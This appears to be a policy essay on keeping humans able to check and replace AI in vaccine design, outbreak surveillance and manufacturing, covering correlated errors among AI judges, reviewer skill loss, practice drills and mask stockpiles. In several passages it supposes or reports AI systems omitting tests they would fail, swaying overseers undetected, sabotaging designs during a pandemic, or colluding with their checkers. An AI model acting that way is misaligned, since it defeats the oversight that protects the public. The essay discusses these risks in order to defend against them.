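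Scientists can test a vaccine in laboratories and trials regardless of who or what designed it. In a laboratory, they can mix a virus with blood serum from vaccinated animals and see whether the virus still infects cells. For a trial, suppose 15,000 people receive a vaccine and 15,000 receive a placebo, and 10 people in the vaccine group and 150 in the placebo group fall ill. Anyone can calculate that the vaccine prevented about 93% of cases (1 − 10/150).

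But people still have to choose the tests. A vaccine can occasionally make a later infection worse, and an experienced scientist would look for that. If the AI that designed the vaccine also chose the tests, it might leave out a test that the vaccine would fail.

People also have to run the tests, because if AI controls the machines that prepare the samples and measure the results, the results are no longer independent of it. A technician could check the machines by putting coded samples of a known good vaccine and a known bad one among the others and seeing whether the machines could tell them apart.

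Finally, people have to interpret the results. The figures of 10 and 150 depend on who counted as ill and which volunteers the analysts left out. If an AI system made those decisions knowing who had received the vaccine, the conclusion could be wrong even if the arithmetic was right. A human statistician could prevent this by withholding the list of who received what from the system until those decisions were final.

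All this takes staff, and *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes an agency still recovering from a mass departure the year before. The shortage has causes other than AI, but it gives the FDA a reason to rely on AI when it has fewer people to check the output.

The FDA says that human experts verify everything that goes into Elsa, how it analyses the material and what it produces. But Regulatory Focus (2025) quoted the FDA's commissioner in June as saying that a task which had taken one reviewer two to three days now took six minutes. Nobody could thoroughly verify two days of scientific analysis in six minutes, though the task may have been simpler than that. FDA officials said staff used to spend about half their time gathering information for reviews, according to Skadden, and a reviewer can quickly confirm that a document is the right one.

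### Does overseeing AI weaken the overseers?

Even if an agency has enough staff, they may become worse at checking the AI's work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents erodes the skills that oversight requires. This position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment.

An agent produces plans, results and requests for permission faster than a person can properly read them. The overseer has to judge each request while keeping track of the agent's goal and what it has already done. Most requests are harmless, so she begins to approve them out of habit. She also takes shortcuts. Experienced software developers, for example, have assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, or that its code was correct because it passed some tests. She also loses practice at the work, as Bainbridge's operators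 did.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in the AI's training. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that the AI did well. If a tired overseer approves a plan because it sounds confident, training may reward the AI for sounding confident. The next version then produces smoother summaries and simpler plans, which people examine even less. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward the AI for approval that no longer shows the work is good.

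The loop is plausible, but the paper presents it as a possibility and doesn't document a case. It is a bigger concern for AI that writes outbreak summaries or deviation reports, where someone's approval may be the only feedback, than for some other tools. The FDA says Elsa does not train on the data its staff enter, so a reviewer's careless approval should not directly change the tool. A vaccine design system can learn from whether a protein held its shape in the laboratory, and a tired reviewer can't change that result.

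Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people documents to judge, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise. They also think AI is improving too fast for people to keep up. These are good reasons to expect difficulty, but the evidence of harm is weaker. Some of it is self-reported, and some comes from an early study of brain activity in people writing essays. The colonoscopy studies give conflicting results on whether a loss of skill lasts once people stop using AI.

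Other critics expect better explanations and records of the AI's reasoning to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help. But judging an explanation takes the same skills that people are losing, and an explanation can be wrong or make people trust the system too much. Better software also does little to help someone who has been approving requests all day.

An AI system might also influence its overseer directly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites Google DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected.

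### Can other AI systems do the checking?

If people can't keep up, they could have a second AI system check the first. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) claims that overseeing autonomous AI while it operates "is only really possible through automation". That is surely right for a task like checking a pump setting every minute. But a second system is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

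AI models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test in which each question had three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

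Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured what this does to a panel of AI judges. Each judge had to pick the better of two answers. If n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors (0 if they err independently, 1 if they always err together), the panel provides about as much evidence as this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

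A panel of ten judges, made from five smaller models with two sets of instructions each, was worth about 3.5 independent judges because the judges' errors had a correlation of about 0.21. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. On these figures, when one of them was wrong, each of the others had roughly a 60% chance of being wrong too. Adding more models with the same correlation would not help much, because the panel could never be worth more than about 1.8 independent judges (1 divided by the correlation).

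Models may share mistakes because they learned from much of the same text, or because developers train them in similar ways. Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause, but they found that question difficulty explained little of the overlap in errors on their main dataset. Even a different kind of AI system may make some of the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with AI models built specifically to make judgements and found that their errors were still correlated.

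Adding five smaller models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's value from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the smaller models were wrong about a third of the time, and the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone. A vaccine laboratory could still use the smaller models by running another experiment whenever they disagreed, though it would get many false alarms. None of these studies tested models on vaccine designs or outbreak reports, so the exact figures may not apply to that work.

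A checker's independence also depends on the information it receives. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) notes that different models can fail together if they rely on the same misleading information or software tools. A second model that reads only the first one's summary of an animal study can't discover that the summary is false. It needs the original measurements and should preferably reach its own conclusion before seeing the first model's. The paper calls using varied models "risk reduction, not proof of trustworthiness".

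Developers can also make two models more alike by training one on the other's output. In experiments on "subliminal learning", researchers instructed a model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained only on those numbers sometimes showed the same preference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when both models come from the same original model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to one method of retraining a model, so it may not be a general danger. Until this is settled, it would be sensible not to train a checker on the output of the system it checks.

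A checker closely related to the model it checks may also have advantages. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained an AI observer to detect another model's hidden traits and predict its behaviour. The observer scored 0.907 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the results suggest that sharing weights with the model helped. Developers may therefore have to choose between a checker that is good at predicting a model's behaviour and one that doesn't share its faults, or pay for both.

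Even a good checker leaves work for people. Suppose one vaccine design in 1,000 is sabotaged, and the checker flags 90% of sabotaged designs and 10% of sound ones. For every sabotaged design it flagged, it would also flag 111 sound ones, and a laboratory would have to find out which one was sabotaged.

More worryingly, the checker may also be misaligned and cooperate with the system it checks. In the discussion of *AI 2027*, Lukas Finnveden suggests that several misaligned superintelligences would probably work together against people. Another commenter replies that one of them might get a better deal by siding with people. Nobody knows which is more likely. The measured correlations don't help because they concern mistakes, not deliberate cooperation.

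### Would aligned AI make human checking unnecessary?

Some people think human checking will become unnecessary as AI becomes better aligned. This view is reasonable because people are often poor checkers. Gaube and colleagues note that human oversight can introduce its own errors and biases. In the diagnosis trial described earlier, GPT-4 alone scored well above the doctors who used it. If an AI system knew far more than any scientist and reliably did what people intended, a human reviewer might mostly delay good vaccines, and people would die during the delay.

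Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They add that training AI on people's preferences may not produce it, because people prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when those answers make them less careful. This is a fair criticism of current methods, but it doesn't show that aligned AI is impossible.

A more basic reply is that people need some way of knowing whether the AI is aligned. In *AI 2027*, the company wrongly believes it has solved alignment. Eli Lifland comments that whether people can learn to evaluate alignment may matter more than whether they can build aligned AI themselves. An aligned system and a misaligned one could both produce excellent vaccines for years, and both would describe themselves as aligned.

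People might be able to tell whether the AI can be trusted by studying the AI itself, as the AI observer does, instead of checking its vaccines. If such methods became reliable enough, people could safely give up some of their skill at checking its products. But even an aligned AI can be wrong about a new virus, and an attacker can still tamper with the AI.

How sure people need to be of an AI's work before they skip a check depends on how much harm the check would cause. Suppose testing a vaccine properly takes ten extra days, in which 50,000 people die, while an undetected serious fault would kill 5 million. If the tests always find the fault, they save lives on average whenever the chance of such a fault is above 1% (50,000 divided by 5 million). To skip them, people would need good evidence that the chance is lower. If an AI system had produced 200 sound designs and no faulty ones, the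 true rate of faults could still be as high as 1.5%, by the same rule of thumb that applies to vaccine trials. Bringing that down to 1% would take 300 sound designs, all of them tested. Even that record would be weak evidence about an AI that planned to produce a faulty design only during a pandemic.

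## What would keep people able to respond, and at what cost?

Testing 300 designs takes scientists who can run the tests and interpret the results, and someone has to keep them in practice between pandemics. The military has a similar problem. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on how people retain skills, points out that soldiers must stay ready for some tasks they may never perform for real in their careers. Aviation and nuclear power have written rules or advice for such cases, though how well these would suit outbreak analysts or vaccine designers is partly guesswork.

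### What pilots and reactor operators practise

The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), a notice from the US aviation regulator, encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions permit, sometimes for a whole departure or arrival. The captain decides, taking into account the weather, traffic and the crew's fatigue. The FAA advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they have scientific evidence for them. Practice on ordinary flights is up to pilots and their airline, but the FAA has added hand-flown manoeuvres, such as recovering from a stall, to the training that airlines must provide. The European regulator's advice, EASA (2013), is similar and also not mandatory.

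Pilots don't seem to fly by hand for long. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, cites data from three large airlines whose pilots flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average. There is no earlier figure to compare this with, so it doesn't prove that the advice failed. The FAA has drawn up a survey asking operators what they did in response to its notice, and the answers would be better evidence.

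Practice seems to help. In Haslbeck and Hoermann's study, *Flying the Needles*, recent practice was a better predictor of how precisely pilots flew than total experience. A thesis by Ebbatson had a similar result. Neither study tested a rule requiring practice, but both suggest that an analyst who spent twenty years reading raw outbreak reports before AI arrived can't rely on that experience forever.

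How often people need to practise depends on the skill. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures and recognising abnormal situations. Casner and colleagues conclude that people must practise these mental skills more often, however well they first learned them.

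People may also be able to keep these skills while using automation if they keep thinking through the task themselves. In Casner and colleagues' simulator study, pilots whose minds wandered more when they had automation tended to be worse at navigating and spotting failures without it. The study was small, though, and pilots with weaker skills may have been more inclined to daydream. Airlines already expect crews to check the computer's planned descent with a rough calculation of their own. An outbreak analyst could similarly choose the day's ten most worrying articles before looking at the AI's choice.

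Nuclear power has stricter rules. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, someone licensed to operate a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to normal duties. Operators also take an operating test every year. Each year they must practise controlling certain equipment manually and responding to emergencies such as a loss of coolant, on a simulator if necessary.

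These rules apply to every operator, so nobody can compare operators who practise with similar ones who don't. The rules do show that an industry can require practice and still function.

### Practice for analysts, reviewers and designers

A surveillance agency could have its analysts work without AI one day a month, so that they stay able to do the work themselves and to check the AI's. If analysts get through twice as many articles with AI as without it, the agency would lose half a day's output out of about 21 working days, or 2.4% of the month's total. The AI could keep running in the background, with its results hidden until the evening. Its urgent alerts would then arrive only a few hours late, and analysts could see what they and the AI had each missed.

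Practising once a month is a guess, based on pilots who lost some of their skill in four months. Agencies could randomly assign analysts to practise monthly or quarterly, then test them after a year on raw reports from past outbreaks. Several agencies would have to take part, because a single one would have too few analysts.

To keep reviewers alert, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an AI's output. Reviewers who miss them can take a break, switch tasks or retrain. Planting errors measures reviewers' capacity to check and probably helps preserve it, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test the method. An employer would need to plant enough errors to identify weak reviewers. A reviewer who catches only 70% of errors has a 17% chance of catching every planted error if there are five, but only a 3% chance if there are ten (0.7¹⁰).

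Someone also has to remove the planted errors before they affect a real batch or alert. Reviewers may learn what planted errors look like, and nobody can plant an error they haven't thought of. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results to judge staff. It would be better to use the results only to decide who needs more practice, because reviewers whose pay depended on them would have a reason to concentrate on spotting the planted errors.

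Rotation gives people practice through real work. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest that long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, should fly short-haul routes more often. An outbreak analyst could spend two months a year with a field team that investigates cases in person. Rotation is disruptive, and it helps only while some teams still work without AI.

Junior staff need posts where they can learn the work. In the earlier example, a country loses 10 vaccine designers a year. If each replacement takes three years to train, the country would have 30 trainees at any time. Assuming each trainee costs $200,000 a year, the total would be $6 million a year, or 1.2% of the $500 million a year that CEPI is seeking for its new strategy. The real cost would be lower, because trainees also do useful work.

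A US law aims to keep design skills in use, though for nuclear weapons. According to the U.S. Code's *Stockpile responsiveness program*, it is US policy to "continually exercise" all the capabilities needed to design and produce them. An earlier version of the law, published by FindLaw, lists among its aims passing on knowledge and direct experience from one generation of designers to the next. The law doesn't show how much practice designers get, but a government could take the same approach to vaccines. It could pay a team to design, without AI, one antigen a year for a virus that has no vaccine, and then to make and test it.

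### One day without AI

A health agency, a laboratory and a factory need a joint exercise to find out whether they could work together without AI, because individual practice can't show this. In the invented example below, ten referees have written a scenario about a new virus from a family that the designers know. A separate crew continues real surveillance with AI. Participants know the month of the exercise but not the day.

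| Time | Who does what | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | IT staff block every AI system, including those built into translation and email software. | An essential tool stops working and nobody has a replacement by 09:00. |
| 09:00 | Eight analysts share out 650 raw articles and spend a minute and a half on each. Fourteen articles describe the new disease. | Nobody has flagged the disease by 11:15. |
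| 11:15 | An analyst phones a hospital doctor, played by a referee, who mentions that three patients work together only if the analyst asks an open question. | The analyst hasn't discovered the link by noon. |
| 12:00 | Laboratory staff compare the virus's genetic sequence with known viruses, using ordinary software. Contact tracers start calling volunteers from a paper list. | The laboratory names the wrong virus family, or the tracers reach fewer than half the contacts by 15:00. |
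| 13:00 | An epidemiologist uses a spreadsheet to estimate how fast cases are doubling. | The estimate is more than twice or less than half the true figure. |
| 14:00 | Vaccine designers look through archived designs, choose an antigen and write down the changes they would make. | They can't explain why the archived design worked. |
| 15:00 | Plant operators run a simulated bioreactor with a fixed feeding rule and a sugar meter that reads too low. | They don't suspect the meter by 17:00. |
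| 16:00 | Staff at the medicines regulator analyse raw data from an invented animal study. The AI-written summary leaves out two sick animals. | They accept the summary. |
| 17:00 | A senior official decides whether to hand out masks. | The official waits for the AI to come back. |

Referees should distinguish between slow work and work that nobody can do. Analysts who finish at 13:00 instead of 11:00 delay the response by two hours, but if the laboratory can't identify the virus, the designers have nothing to work on. A team that fails should train and try again within three months. The designers would need several more weeks to finish a design, so the referees would have to assess the design separately.

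With 60 participants for one day and 10 referees for ten days each, the exercise takes 160 person-days. At $600 a day, that is $96,000, or just under $200,000 a year for two exercises. This is cheap, but two days a year are not enough to keep skills fresh. The main benefit is finding out what no longer works, such as a laboratory program that needs an AI service. Even a team that does well might struggle in a real pandemic, which would last much longer and might not resemble anything the referees imagined.

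### Plants, paper and archived designs

A vaccine plant can practise working without AI while it makes products that people need. A plant that makes 50 batches a year could run four with the fixed feeding rule instead of AI. If those four yielded a fifth less, the plant would lose 1.6% of its annual output. In return, its operators would get practice, and the regulator would get the evidence it would need to let the plant switch to the fixed rule in a pandemic.

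The plant should preferably make something with regular demand, such as seasonal flu vaccine. A plant kept only for pandemics needs a subsidy every year, its staff get little practice, and its owners may let it run down, as happened with the adenovirus vaccine.

Paper forms, phone lists and simple spreadsheets cost very little and keep people able to act, provided they know how to use them. These tools also go out of date. Staff should therefore use them in every exercise and correct any wrong phone numbers they find.

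If an archive doesn't explain why an AI-made antigen works, a laboratory could make versions of it, each with one of the AI's changes undone, and see which lose their shape. The results would help scientists adapt the design and judge the AI's next one. Testing every design in a library this way would be too much work, so it makes most sense for designs against the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic.

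### Which tasks are worth the delay?

This practice takes time away from work that could save lives now. If a vaccine design team spends two of its 48 working weeks practicing without AI and makes no progress on its project in that time, a 100-day job will take about 104 days. For a vaccine that would prevent 50,000 deaths a year, a four-day delay means about 550 more deaths.

That is a good reason not to practise on an urgent project. The team could work on a vaccine that nobody is waiting for, or redo an old design without looking at the original. It should also stop practising during an outbreak, much as the FAA expects pilots to consider the weather and traffic before they turn off the autopilot.

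Practice is most worthwhile for skills that take a long time to relearn and that people would need early in a pandemic, especially if mistakes are hard to spot. These include judging raw outbreak reports, interpreting animal and trial data, stabilising an unfamiliar antigen and setting up a new production process. People don't need to practise removing duplicate laboratory reports or adjusting a bioreactor's oxygen minute by minute, because ordinary software can do both. Health agencies can train contact tracers quickly, so they need a few people who can teach contact tracing more than a large team in constant practice.

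### Masks and protected buildings

Physical defences reduce how much skill people need. Andrew Snyder-Beattie runs the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he set out a "four pillars" plan for the worst pandemics: personal protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, early detection, and medical countermeasures. He describes it as a plan to buy time until countermeasures are ready.

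People are handing over work like detection and countermeasures to AI. Masks and protected buildings need much less expertise because they work physically. A filter traps particles whether or not anyone has identified the virus, and a stored mask doesn't depend on a server. People can also test both in advance without knowing what the next pathogen will be.

Snyder-Beattie recommends an elastomeric respirator, a soft silicone mask with replaceable filters. He says people can wear it for six months without changing the filters. The podcast's host had paid about $50 for each of his. Snyder-Beattie is "reasonably confident" of getting the price down to $10, for example with cheaper silicone and one filter instead of two, and thinks $5 would be ideal. Current testing suggests a shelf life of 20 years, though he would like more tests.

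A $10 mask that lasts 20 years costs 50 cents per person per year, or $170 million a year for 340 million Americans. At $5 a mask, the total would be $85 million a year, and at $50 it would be $850 million. If a $10 mask lasted only ten years, the total would be $340 million a year. The government would have to pay the full $3.4 billion for $10 masks at the start. If it borrowed the money at 4% interest over 20 years, it would pay about $250 million a year. Storage, delivery and spare filters would cost extra.

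Snyder-Beattie says such a stockpile would be two orders of magnitude cheaper than US missile defence, which costs about $10 billion a year. At $10 a mask, it would be about 59 times cheaper, somewhat less than he claims. Masks for 30 million essential workers would cost $300 million, or $15 million a year over 20 years.

Snyder-Beattie says the mask filters out 99% of particles in both directions, so if two people both wear one, the particles passing between them fall by a factor of 10,000. This requires a good fit. He says the mask fits 90% of faces at the first attempt, and he warned the host that his beard would be a problem. If nine people in ten breathe in 1% of the particles around them and the tenth breathes in half, the average is 5.9%, which is a protection factor of 17 instead of 100. Helping that tenth person find a mask that fits would do more good than giving everyone a better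 filter. The masks are also hard to talk through and get wet inside, so people will take them off at times.

Snyder-Beattie suggests protecting buildings with ultraviolet light, air filters, or vapours such as triethylene glycol, a chemical used in processing natural gas. He cites studies from the 1940s in which such a vapour reduced airborne pathogens by a factor of about 10,000. He expects a factor of about 30 in real buildings, where air moves in and out. He believes the vapour is very safe but would like more studies of long-term exposure. Nobody has worked out how to distribute and use it in an emergency, so this pillar is much less ready than the masks.

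### Would this buy enough time?

People without AI might respond too slowly to a pathogen engineered to spread fast and kill. The usual reply is that masks and protected buildings would limit its spread while people work, so they wouldn't need to match AI's speed. Whether these defences would give people enough time depends on how long the response takes and how much transmission they stop.

If people needed 90 days for the design and everything else took as long as it did in 2020, authorisation would come 416 days after the release of the virus's sequence. The table uses a simple calculation to show what could happen in that time in a country of 340 million. It starts with 1,000 infected people, each of whom would infect three others, with five days between rounds of infection. It ignores immunity, which would slow the later stages.

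| Share of transmission stopped | People infected by each case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Infections reach the size of the population in about two months |
| Half | 1.5 | Infections reach the size of the population in about five months |
| About 63% | 1.1 | About 30 million infections by day 416 |
| 70% | 0.9 | About 10,000 infections, and the outbreak dies out |

Stopping half of transmission would give people three months, which is far too little, but stopping 70% would give them as much time as they need. Even perfect masks could stop that much only if at least 70% of infections would otherwise happen where people wear them. Many people would catch the virus at home, where they eat and sleep unmasked, so families would also need to separate the sick and clean the air. For a virus that infected ten people per case, the defences would have to stop 91% of transmission to achieve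 the same result.

Snyder-Beattie thinks people would make more effort against a deadlier disease than they did against Covid-19. That seems likely if they can see others dying. Their willingness would not help against a disease that kills people years after infection, as HIV does, because nobody would know they needed a mask. Masks also protect people only once they wear them, and in this example every five days of delay triples infections. A country with a mask for every citizen would therefore still need people who could detect an outbreak without AI.

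He also worries about pathogens that persist in soil and air. One example is mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical bacteria made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. Staying at home would not be enough to protect people from such pathogens, and he is unsure whether the masks would be.

For a visible disease that spreads from person to person, the plan could work if most people wore their masks properly. Fourteen months would be long enough to train contact tracers and laboratory staff for routine tasks, but vaccine designers need three years of training, so a country with masks would still have to keep a design team.

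### Who would pay, and who requires it?

The trainees and exercises described above would cost a little over $6 million a year, much less than the $170 million for a national mask stockpile at the target price. But governments have to pay staff every year, while they can buy masks once and store them. US health agencies have recently lost staff, so they may find it hard to pay people to practise for something that might never happen.

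Defence budgets may be a better source of money, because defence ministries are used to paying for things they hope never to use. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* describes an August 2026 report from the research organisation RAND that presents public health preparedness as deterrence, because attackers have less reason to use a weapon that would do little damage. Snyder-Beattie suggests that good defences could also make biological weapons less attractive to a hostile AI system. Neither claim is easy to test.

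Philanthropists could also buy masks. Snyder-Beattie thinks a group of them could afford enough for essential workers even if governments did nothing. Donors would be less suited to paying to maintain skills, which would suffer whenever a donor lost interest. Vaccine companies could bear the 1.6% loss of output from batches made without AI, but few would volunteer to if their competitors did not, so regulators would probably have to require such batches.

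It is unclear whether any government requires its health agencies or vaccine designers to keep a fallback that works without AI. The EU's rule on backups for critical computer systems comes close, but it covers only drug manufacturers. A better rule could copy the nuclear industry's and require a minimum amount of practice each quarter, supervised work for anyone who has fallen behind, and a yearly test without AI.

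Funders could act sooner than lawmakers. CEPI, for example, could ask the manufacturers it supports to make a few batches a year without AI.
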